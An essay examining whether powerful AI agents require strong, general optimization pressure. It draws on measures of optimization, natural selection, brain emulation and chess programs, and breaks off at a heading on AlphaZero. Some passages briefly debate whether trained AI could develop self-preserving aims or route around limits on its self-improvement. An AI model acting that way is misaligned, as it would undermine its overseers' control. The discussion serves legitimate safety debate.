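# Can powerful AI agents be built without heavy optimization pressure?

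## The claim, and how to measure optimization pressure

Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a score, called the objective, and producing candidate versions of the system. They keep or adjust these versions according to their scores, often millions of times, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. Writers on AI safety use the term "optimization pressure" for selecting a system, by training, search or design, to score well on some objective. Dog breeders and natural selection also exert optimization pressure, although natural selection has no written objective.

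In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this prediction in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Agents here are systems that choose actions toward ends. Yudkowsky predicted that any agent capable enough to affect whether humanity survives will probably have undergone strong and general optimization pressure. He put the probability at 75%.

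Two arguments support the thesis, and either would be enough. The accessible-route argument is that the ways of building a powerful agent that are feasible with the knowledge, money and time people have tend to rely on strong and general optimization. The self-optimization argument is that a powerful agent would then apply such pressure to itself, which Yudkowsky thought would be harder to prevent than optimization during construction. A commenter took the self-optimization argument to rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same useful means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of that idea fail to establish it in a strong form.

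The accessible-route argument can be checked against the history of AI, because there are records of how AI systems were built. The claim is also fairly modest, since "tend to" allows exceptions. Someone could in principle produce a powerful agent by typing at random, but this is no objection because nobody will build one that way. A method would count against the claim if people could afford and understand it, and if it produced a powerful agent with little selection or only selection of a narrow kind.

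### What the thesis was for

Yudkowsky wanted the thesis as a premise for the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent might prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and pay $50 for a taxi each time it can move to a city it prefers. After three rides it has spent $150 and is back where it started. Nearly any kind of selection works against this habit, because programmers would notice and fix it, a learning agent would earn less reward for it, or a rival without it would do better. So pressure that is "strong enough and general enough" should remove every such blunder that a human could foresee, and people may then reason about a powerful agent as if its beliefs and preferences were consistent.

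An agent that became powerful without much selection could keep circular preferences, such as those that lead it to pay for taxi rides from city to city and back to where it started. Yudkowsky listed this as a loophole in the coherence argument, and he advised against basing a safety plan on an unsupported assumption of coherence.

The taxi case also shows why Yudkowsky needed the word "general". If an agent is selected only for its performance at one task, it may never meet circumstances in which circular preferences harm it, and then even strong pressure will leave those preferences in place. The thesis therefore depends on what "strong" and "general" mean, but Yudkowsky defined neither word when he stated it.

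### Three readings of "general"

A commenter on the Arbital entry suggested three possible meanings of "general". It could mean the opposite of narrow, as in "general intelligence", so that the pressure rewards success in many domains. It could mean pressure along many axes, so that many of the agent's traits come under selection. Or it could mean pressure toward being a general optimizer, an agent that is good at achieving whatever it aims at. The commenter saw no important difference between the last meaning and the other two.

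Pressure on many traits is different from pressure on many tasks. Breeders select greyhounds for one task, running fast, but this changes the heart, lungs, legs and temperament. If "general" meant many traits, almost all optimization would qualify, since selecting on a single score usually changes many parts of a system. If it meant selection for being a general optimizer, the description of the pressure would already include the outcome. We could then no longer ask whether narrow selection sometimes produces broad ability, which is one of the more interesting questions.

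The many-domains reading avoids both problems. On this reading, general pressure is selection for success across many different tasks rather than one. An outsider can check for it in the record of what the builders rewarded, without examining the system's internals. A single score can cover many tasks, as a decathlon total does, so using one score doesn't prove that the pressure is narrow. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a score for predicting text covers both physics homework and love letters, and people disagree about whether that is one task or thousands.

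### Optimization of an agent, and optimization by it

The thesis is about the optimization applied to an agent, which is easy to confuse with the optimization the agent performs. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) discusses a bottle cap, which designers have optimized to keep water in a bottle but which optimizes nothing itself. A thermostat does a little steering, a plant pursues complicated ends with no goal written down inside it, and a chess program examines many moves before it plays one.

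Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process builds and scores candidates one after another, then returns a single result, so failed candidates waste only effort. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and every decision in it counts. Each process can contain the other. Engineers often find a good controller by selection, and the most powerful controllers they know how to build run a selection process while they operate, as the chess program does. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same nesting in markets and organisms, where a slow outer process such as bankruptcy or death trains and constrains a fast inner one that learns.

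Optimization of an agent is usually selection, which is easier to measure than control. With selection, the set of candidates and the score are both explicit, so one can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. With control, only one path happened, so it has to be compared with paths that did not happen, and people can disagree about which of those to count. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, adds that selection also acts on which systems exist at all, since some projects continue and others close. This source of optimization is separate from the builders' training and the agent's own efforts.

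### KANSI, the proposed counterexample

Yudkowsky wrote that his thesis would be false if, for example, an intelligence got its power from known algorithms and a great deal of computing, and somebody then prevented it from modifying itself or creating other agents. The copy of the entry now on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Bagiński's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (2025), calls this scenario KANSI, short for "known-algorithm non-self-improving".

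In the fuller version of the KANSI scenario, a group runs algorithms that people already understand on a computing cluster as large as Google's or Amazon's. The resulting system can solve problems such as protein folding and the design of nanotechnology. The builders watch it continuously and do not let it improve itself. Several hard problems would then become easier, including reflective stability, the question of whether an agent keeps its goals when it rewrites its own thinking. But the builders give up whatever ability self-improvement would have brought, and a less careful group might overtake them. Intending to prevent self-improvement is also not enough. Humans cannot rewire their own brains, but they disliked doing arithmetic in their heads and so invented calculators. A KANSI system dissatisfied with its own way of thinking might likewise build tools from whatever was around it.

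KANSI is, by construction, a counterexample to the self-optimization argument. Whether it is also a counterexample to the accessible-route argument depends on the algorithm, and KANSI's algorithms are usually described as "akin to deep learning". Deep learning is a known algorithm for producing unknown ones. People understand the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical weights to improve its score, but they do not understand the network it produces. Running such a procedure with a lot of computing power applies a lot of selection, so a system built that way has undergone a great deal of optimization pressure before anyone places restrictions on it. By Yudkowsky's own logic, such a system cannot negate the thesis, because he required KANSI to defeat both arguments at once.

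Suppose instead that the known algorithm is a fixed procedure that does not learn, such as a search through possible plans. Then the extra computing power goes into optimization by the system, and the system's own history of selection may be short. This version seems closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since his coherence entry mentions overdriving a fixed set of algorithms. There is still some optimization pressure behind such an algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is a highly optimized object that a person found among a vast number of procedures that do not work. But it was selected for a single task. A KANSI system of this kind, if anyone could build one powerful enough, would therefore be a counterexample to the "general" part of the claim more than to the "strong" part.

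### Bits of selection

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Optimization* proposed measuring the strength of optimization in bits. The strength is −log₂ p, where p is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the objective, as the one that occurred. One bit means that half of all outcomes would have done as well, and 20 bits means that about one in a million would have. Matching an outcome that took b bits of optimization would take 2^b random tries on average.

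His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, so the Corolla is strongly optimized, though it is not optimal, since faster and safer cars exist. Confusing "optimized" with "optimal" leads people to wrongly deny that a mediocre product came from strong selection.

The measure's most serious known weakness is its dependence on a baseline. "Random" always means random with respect to some distribution. A competent sonnet is extremely rare among random strings of letters but only somewhat rare among a competent poet's drafts. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) makes a version of this point about people who take their own minds as the baseline. Solutions that are obvious to them don't seem improbable, so they see no achievement in a machine that finds them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay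 that reviews several candidate measures, uses a default distribution for what would happen if the agent did nothing. One commenter objected that choosing this distribution was practically the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the number of bits is right only if the baseline already reflects that difference.

Counting outcomes is also a problem because it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Of eight equally likely outcomes, the second best always scores two bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the third. The obvious fix is to use how good each outcome is instead of its rank, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports that attempts at this had problems too. In one version, adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and never occurs can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low.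 In another, doubling the numbers that express the preferences doubles the bits, even though the preferences have not changed. The paper ends without a satisfactory formula.

Another way to cheat is to pick the objective after seeing the outcome. Wherever a rock lies, some ranking of positions puts that spot first. This is less of a worry with trained AI systems, because their builders wrote the score down beforehand. The baseline is a bigger problem, because nobody can count what share of all possible settings of a large network would do as well as the trained one. Yudkowsky conceded that exact figures can't be calculated for most real problems. Bits of selection are mainly useful for comparisons, and for small cases where they can be calculated.

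### The best of 1,024

Best-of-n is one such case. It draws n candidates at random from a baseline, scores them, and keeps the best. With n = 1,024 and no ties, on average about one in 1,025 baseline candidates would score at least as well as the winner, or 10 bits of selection.

Language model researchers tend instead to measure how far the procedure moves the system's outputs from the baseline. They use KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over the new procedure's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the baseline. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

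For best-of-n the sum is short. Label each candidate with its percentile u in the baseline, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Among winners, a candidate at percentile u is n·u^(n−1) times as common as in the baseline. The logarithm of that is ln n + (n−1)·ln u, and the average of ln u among winners is −1/n. Hence

KL divergence = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 1,024 this is 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (8.6 bits). It is less than 10 bits because it averages over all winners, lucky and unlucky. For large n, the difference approaches one nat.

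The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that no two candidates tie and none comes up twice. Several papers had applied it to language models as though it always held. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it gives only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of possible outputs. They also showed that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With 1,024 candidates, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nat only if no output has a probability above about one in 21 million, a condition that long answers usually meet but one-word answers do not.

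Their counterexample is a fair coin with heads preferred. The best of 1,024 tosses is almost always heads. The formula gives 8.6 bits, but the true divergence can't exceed one bit, because heads already made up half the distribution. The bits of selection also come to one, and more tosses can't raise either figure above one bit.

Even where the formula holds, the "distance" depends on the direction of measurement. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound more generally and tabulates others. In the reverse direction, which measures how surprising ordinary outputs would be to someone who expected winners, the bound is n − 1 − ln n. For 1,024 candidates, that is about 1,016 nats instead of 5.9.

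### Blind and step-by-step selection

Best-of-n selects once, but most of the selection that has produced anything interesting happens in steps. Richard Dawkins devised the standard illustration of the difference for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters. Each character may be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or roughly 10^40. A machine that had typed ten million random strings every second since the beginning of the universe would have produced about 10^24 by now, and the phrase would almost certainly not be among them.

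Dawkins's program started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was closest to the target phrase, and repeated the process with that copy. In the run he printed, the phrase appeared in generation 43, and the program took about half an hour on a slow computer of the time. *War of the Weasels*, a reply to creationist critics of the program, points out that the fixed target was there purely for teaching, and that working genetic algorithms in industry and research don't use such a precise description of the answer. Dawkins himself said that natural selection has no distant target either.

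To compare the two methods at equal effort, suppose each generation had 100 copies, so that 43 generations scored 4,300 strings. The best of 4,300 blind guesses would typically match the phrase in six of its 28 characters. About one random string in 2,000 does that well, so blind guessing achieves 11 bits. The step-by-step method reaches the phrase itself, which is 133 bits.

The steps work because the score gives partial credit. A string with seven characters right scores above a string with six, so selection can keep the better one. If Dawkins had scored only complete matches, every copy in every generation would have tied at zero, and his program would have done no better than random typing. Nobody has enough computing power to find a 133-bit target by blind search, but a home computer can find it if the score rises along the way. This matters for the accessible-route argument because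 powerful agents are surely rare among possible systems, so any feasible route to one needs selection in steps, knowledge that lets a designer skip the search, or a copy of something that selection has already produced.

### Four quantities that people run together

Discussions of "how much optimization" went into a system often conflate four amounts: the computing power spent, the information the selection process receives from the objective, the distance moved from the starting point, and the rarity of the result, measured in bits of selection. Simple cases are enough to show that these amounts differ. The figures below are calculated from the examples above.

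| Procedure | Candidates scored | Information received about the objective | Distance moved (KL divergence) | Rarity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 draws, no ties | 1,024 | at most 10 bits | 8.6 bits | about 10 bits |
| Best of 1,024 tosses of a fair coin | 1,024 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best of 4,300 random strings, scored against Dawkins's phrase | 4,300 | at most 12 bits | under 11 bits | about 11 bits |
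| 43 generations of 100 copies, scored against the same phrase | 4,300 | 133 bits | 133 bits | 133 bits |

Computing power is the easiest of the four measures to look up and the least informative. The coin-tosser does as much work as someone drawing 1,024 candidates but gets a tenth of the selection. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that a measure that ignores the resources used will usually rank exhaustive search as the best algorithm. Yudkowsky had already addressed this in the essay by dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. He rated evolution as stupid on that scale. Usage of the terms varies, and one reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* reserves "pressure" for effort and "power" for results. The thesis concerns results, so strong pressure here means selection that leaves only a tiny fraction of the candidates a stated baseline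 would produce, however few resources it uses.

The amount of information selection receives limits what it can do. Choosing one copy in 100 provides at most 6.6 bits, so 43 generations could have provided up to 286 bits. Singling out one phrase among 10^40 takes 133 bits. A blind guess with a yes-or-no answer provides only on the order of 10^−38 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no. The rate of information differs enormously between methods of training AI. Predicting text provides a signal for every word or fragment of a word, while rewarding only the final result provides one signal per attempt.

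Distance and rarity can differ, although they are close in all four rows, which may be why people treat them as the same thing. Random drift, for example, can move the genes of a small population far from where they began without any selection for fitness. So a system that has changed a great deal in training has not necessarily been under strong pressure toward anything in particular.

### Four questions for every route

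Testing the accessible-route argument means asking the same four questions about each known way of building capable systems. What did the builders, or nature, score? How strong was the selection, relative to a stated baseline? How broad was it, measured by the number of tasks on which success was rewarded? Would less selection have been enough?

The last of these questions is the hardest to answer because it concerns systems that mostly do not exist. The best evidence is a pair of systems of similar ability, one of which was produced by weaker or narrower selection. Deliberate attempts to limit optimization are also relevant, such as quantilizers, which are agents designed to pick at random from among their better options instead of always taking the best. Systems that learn by imitation need careful treatment, because their own training may seem to involve little optimization pressure even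 when strong selection produced the system they imitate.

Dawkins's program scored strings by how many characters matched a line of Shakespeare. The selection was very strong, at 133 bits against a baseline of random typing, and any weaker selection would have left a letter wrong. It was also as narrow as selection can be, because the winning string is useful only as that phrase. So optimization pressure can certainly be strong without being general when the product is a line of Shakespeare. But narrow selection may not be able to produce an agent that acts effectively in a great many situations.

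## Natural selection, and copying the brain it produced

Natural selection produced the human brain, the only known general intelligence that engineers did not make. Gene variants spread when their carriers left more surviving offspring than other members of the species. Reproduction was the only criterion, but early humans had to find food, avoid predators, keep allies and raise children to meet it, so the selection pressure was general in the sense that it covered many tasks. It did not cover every human ability, since being able to do calculus did not help our ancestors have more children.

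The strength of the pressure is harder to estimate. Biologists have argued for more than sixty years about how much information selection can put into a genome in one generation.

### The argument for one bit per generation

The low estimate goes back to J. B. S. Haldane, who showed that the number of deaths it takes to establish a new gene variant does not depend on how useful the variant is. A slight advantage spreads the deaths over more generations. Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number of deaths equals the information the population gains, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts.

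Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, put the argument in terms of family size. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays level, on average two of the children breed. Selection has kept one in eight, which is three bits. With N offspring per couple, the limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit. Many have more than four offspring per couple, but luck also kills some of the fittest. The whole gene pool shares this one bit. If one variant raises the number of offspring by 50% and another raises it by 1%, an animal with only the first will usually outbreed an animal with only the second, and the weaker variant gets little of the available selection.

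Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how large a genome selection could maintain. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. Removing a harmful error takes one death on average, even if the error is mild, because a mild error reaches more carriers before it kills one. One bit of selection would then protect about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. Yudkowsky checked this with a small program in which each couple had four children and the better half survived, but the results did not match his calculation. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the information selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that holds generally, all three billion bases of the human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept his broader belief that selection works slowly.

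### Why sex may raise the limit

In 1999, David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, published a model in which a population gains information much faster with sex than without it. Each genome in the model has G positions, each of them good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura. If each child mixes the genomes of two parents, the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation.

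The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. With random genomes, the number of good positions averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. For 100 million positions, the standard deviation is 5,000. Killing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 positions. If the survivors reproduced by cloning, their offspring would resemble them, the spread would shrink, and further gains would depend on new mutations. Recombination mixes the survivors' good and bad positions into new combinations, which restores most of the spread before the next cull. At that rate, the population would approach a perfect genome within a few tens of thousands of generations, compared with tens of millions if it gained one position per generation.

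This doesn't violate information theory, because a list of which animals died before breeding can hold nearly one bit for every animal born, far more than one bit for the whole population. Populations that reproduce by cloning can use very little of that information, and those that reproduce sexually can use more.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects MacKay's model because the effects of real genes do not simply add together. He published the log₂(N/2) limit in 1995 and argued that it holds under sexual reproduction, though he concedes that his proof was not rigorous. In MacKay's model, any good position can be swapped with any bad one without harming the organism, whereas a protein works only if its whole sequence folds properly. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. Unlike MacKay, Worden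 measures information that shows up in bodies and behaviour, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit, however many DNA bases are responsible.

Worden seems right about new organs, which need many parts to fit together, but he probably goes too far when he calls additive fitness irrelevant to every living species. Many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, and these effects may be roughly additive over small changes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound on the information a population can gain per generation. They found that selection gains the most information from a given amount of variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each location in the genome. They also found that Kimura's rule equating the cost of selection with information holds very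 generally for asexual populations but fails once there is recombination. So one bit per generation is not a law for mammals, though nobody has observed a mammal species gaining thousands of useful bits per generation.

### How much the genome holds

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show why the following calculation is unreliable. The human genome would fill about 700 megabytes, and at least 7% of it is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. Seven percent of 700 megabytes is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 English books.

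Their counterexample is a simple model of evolution in which every position in the genome affects the value of every other. A population starts with a random genome of five million positions and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single change would improve it. This takes only about 17 mutations on average, because the population soon gets stuck on a small local peak. Any further change is then harmful, so all five million positions are under purifying selection, and the counting method attributes ten million bits to selection even though the genome is still almost entirely the original random string. Real genomes lie between this extreme and MacKay's, so the size of the genome sets an upper limit of 700 megabytes on what selection stored there but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the actual amount.

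Most of whatever information selection stored concerns cells, blood, bone and immunity, which humans share with animals that cannot talk. Worden concludes from his own limit that evolution must have added very little design information to the human brain in the last two million years, compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. At 25 years per generation, two million years is 80,000 generations. If the brain gained less than one bit in each, the total is under 10 kilobytes, about the length of a magazine article. That figure depends on the disputed limit, but if it is even roughly right, the step from ape to human took little selection compared with what came before.

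### What a lifetime adds

An adult human brain has around 86 billion neurons and on the order of 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Recording even one bit per synapse would take about 12 million megabytes, some 18,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections, and instead contains rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

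A short rule can produce a vast number of similar connections, so the size gap alone does not prove that people learn most of what they know. The contents of an adult mind are better evidence. A child born in Korea and adopted by a French family grows up speaking French, and no gene holds the rules of chess or the faces of the neighbours. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. That is around 125 megabytes, more than twice the naive count for everything selection put into the genome.

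Evolution selected brains that could learn, and those brains gained the rest of their abilities by learning. To reproduce the result, people could try to repeat the selection, copy a finished brain, or design a learning procedure and use it to train a system.

### The price of rerunning evolution

In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to rerun evolution. She used all the computation that nervous systems had performed in the course of evolution as one reference point for how much it might take to train AI capable of transforming the economy.

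She multiplied three rough numbers. The first animals with neurons appeared about 10^16 seconds ago, which is several hundred million years. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment, based on estimates of the number of nematodes, which are tiny worms. She gave each animal the computing power of a nematode's nervous system, about 10^4 arithmetic operations per second. Large brains hardly change the answer because large animals are much rarer. The product is 10^41 operations.

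Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its Grok 4 model in 2025. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger, and she gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. A single human lifetime takes far less computation. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, performs 10^24 in total. Companies have already used more than that to train a model, although Cotra expected machine learning to need more than a human does.

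The evolutionary figure could be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, with weather, prey and disease. But it could also be too high, because evolution mostly optimized things an engineer would skip, such as immune systems, and did not specifically select for intelligence. An engineer could score intelligence directly and discard poor candidates early.

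Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth does not show that a similar process would do so again, because any being able to consider the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Observers would look back on a successful evolutionary history whether intelligence evolves on every suitable planet or on only one in 10^30. In the second case, engineers might have to repeat the whole 10^41-operation run 10^30 times.

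How far this undermines the argument depends on how observers should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. On one view, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist, so our existence supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Our existence gives no such support if a person should instead reason as a random member of whatever group of observers exists, as another view holds.

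Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence less affected by this selection effect. Octopuses and crows solve problems and remember well, although their lineages split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but their existence did not depend on octopuses being clever. So complex learning is probably not a fluke once animals with nervous systems exist. We can infer much less from this evidence about how hard the earlier steps were, or the last step from clever animal to scientist.

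Rerunning evolution would thus apply strong and general selection, but it would take more compute than anyone has, so it does not count as an accessible route. Cotra's figure does not show whether a route that needs less compute must use the same kind of pressure.

### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

Copying the brain would avoid the search altogether. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, describes how to do this with an emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original brain would.

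To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. To reconstruct its wiring, software aligns the images, follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To simulate the brain, researchers assign each neuron and synapse equations that describe how it responds to signals, then run the equations on a computer, ideally with a simulated body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

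Researchers have completed wiring maps for small animals. John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. The FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses, after about 33 person-years of checking by hand. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million synapses, along with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has over a million times the volume of that piece of cortex.

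Simulation is much further behind. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly brain from the FlyWire map, in which every neuron follows the same simple firing rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that drive feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, but the model is far from a copy of a fly. Even for the worm, whose map is 40 years old, no simulation reproduces the full range of behaviour.

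Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and roughly how big it is. They do not show how a neuron's electrical properties vary, how chemicals such as dopamine alter its responses, or how the synapse changes when the animal learns. A human emulation that lacked the rules for how synapses change could not form new memories.

Engineers could fill gaps in a brain scan by training the copy, but that brings optimization back in. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) knew the wiring of part of the fly's visual system but not the strengths and time constants of its neurons. They trained those unknown values so that the network would detect motion, and its neurons then responded much as real ones do. A thorough enough scan would need little such training, but a poor one might need so much that engineers would be building a new system based on the brain's wiring rather than copying the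 brain.

Nobody can yet make a faithful emulation of a human, but one might well be a powerful agent, since its owners could run many copies, perhaps faster than a biological brain. The copying would involve almost no selection for ability. But a random arrangement of parts would be exactly as unlikely to produce the copy as the original, just as reprinting Dawkins's *Hamlet* line takes no search but still yields a 133-bit string. The emulation would inherit the results of evolution's strong, general pressure, along with everything the person had learned. Copying therefore shows that a builder can avoid applying the pressure, but it doesn't provide a powerful agent that lacks an optimized history.

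### Whether training resembles evolution

Writers on AI risk often use human evolution to predict what training will produce. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, used the comparison on the Clearer Thinking podcast to argue that good behaviour during training is weak evidence about a more capable system. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but once they became clever enough, they invented contraception. By analogy, strong selection on a score can produce a very capable agent with aims of its own.

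Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the comparison matches up the wrong parts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he likens the genome to the code of a learning algorithm, and a human lifetime to a training run. AI development that resembled evolution would need an automated outer search over learning algorithms, with a full training run to test each candidate. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and automate only minor adjustments, because the full search would take an enormous amount of computation and people are good at designing algorithms.

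Quintin Pope used a similar distinction to argue against a more specific prediction, Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Human abilities did increase sharply with little genetic change. Pope's explanation, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that brains learn throughout life but genes pass on almost none of that learning, so for most of history each generation started nearly from nothing. Once culture let people hand down their knowledge, abilities began to accumulate across generations. AI training changes the network's weights directly and keeps the changes, so there is no comparable loss of learning that, once stopped, would produce a similar jump.

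Both arguments suggest that engineers can avoid most of the optimization evolution did, because human understanding can replace the outer search. Neither implies that a system can become capable without the inner part, learning within a lifetime. A training run that plays the role of a lifetime still adjusts a network an enormous number of times to improve its score, and it probably has to cover many tasks to stand in for a human lifetime.

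In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that selection shapes AI systems but disputes what it selects for. He points out that every animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that stayed alive long enough to breed, so everything else they evolved depended on self-preservation. Developers instead select parameters, network designs and training methods for how well they do on tasks people care about, not for the system's own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding cattle and dogs for usefulness, and expects it to produce systems that apply their intelligence when asked and have no drive to persist.

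The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the same side in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasting the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, programmed goals of digital systems. But "programmed" is a poor description of networks that nobody wrote by hand. Drexler's comparison with farm animals also has a weakness, because breeders began with animals that already had drives. Their results therefore don't show which drives would appear in a network that starts from random weights.

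Soares replies that selection for success is enough. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he says a system "wants" a result if it keeps steering toward it and finds another path when one is blocked. A system that couldn't do this would fail at long tasks in a world full of surprises. Training that rewards completing such tasks will therefore tend to select for wanting, even if survival is never part of the score. One commenter objected that a person can draw up a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. The answer in the same discussion was that this example shows only that someone can plan a particular thing without wanting it, not that someone can plan without wanting anything at all.

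Drexler and Soares disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler grants that language models learn goal-directed habits from human writing, and that reinforcement learning with extended interaction can also lead to goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls these risks contingent, because developers could choose other methods. He also proposes dividing large projects among systems that plan, carry out bounded tasks and check results, while people make the decisions. Soares's argument covers only a system that has to pursue a distant result by itself. Concluding that such a system would protect its own existence requires a further claim, instrumental convergence, which Thorstad disputes.

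None of this shows that a capable system can be built without strong or general selection. Drexler's systems undergo selection that is both strong and general. If he is right, such selection need not produce an agent with aims of its own, and a system that waits for instructions could have undergone all the pressure Yudkowsky had in mind.

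## Chess programs built by hand, by self-play and by imitation

Engineers can't yet rerun evolution or copy a human brain, so neither route has produced a system to compare with others. Chess allows a comparison because engineers have built programs of roughly grandmaster strength in three ways: writing the program's judgement largely by hand, training it from scratch on games against itself, and training it to imitate another program.

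Random moves almost never produce good chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. Suppose that three of them are good enough for a grandmaster and that a game lasts 40 moves. A program that moved at random would then play a game without a mistake once in 10^40 tries, which is 133 bits of selection, the same as typing Dawkins's line of Shakespeare at random. These numbers are only illustrative, since some positions have a dozen good moves and others have one. But any method of building a strong chess program needs a lot of selection somewhere, whether in the designers' work, in training, during play, or in a teacher that the program imitates.

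### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue chose each move by searching through its options, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on until it had to stop. It then rated the positions at the ends of these lines with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning saved most of the work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program had found one that refuted it.

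Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue would examine about 36 billion positions to choose among about 30 moves. Each choice amounts to at most five bits of selection, or about 200 bits over a 40-move game. Search during play therefore uses a huge amount of computation for each bit.

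Deep Blue's evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge of chess. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, gives the example of a rook behind one of its own pawns. The pawn normally blocks the rook, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would have had on an open line. This rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. The designers found many of the features by studying games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

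People did this selection step by step. When a machine lost, experts found what it had evaluated wrongly, and the designers added or adjusted a feature. Deep Blue thus got almost none of its strength from automated training. The optimization came from its designers, who drew on centuries of other people's chess, and from the search during play.

### AlphaZero's training loop

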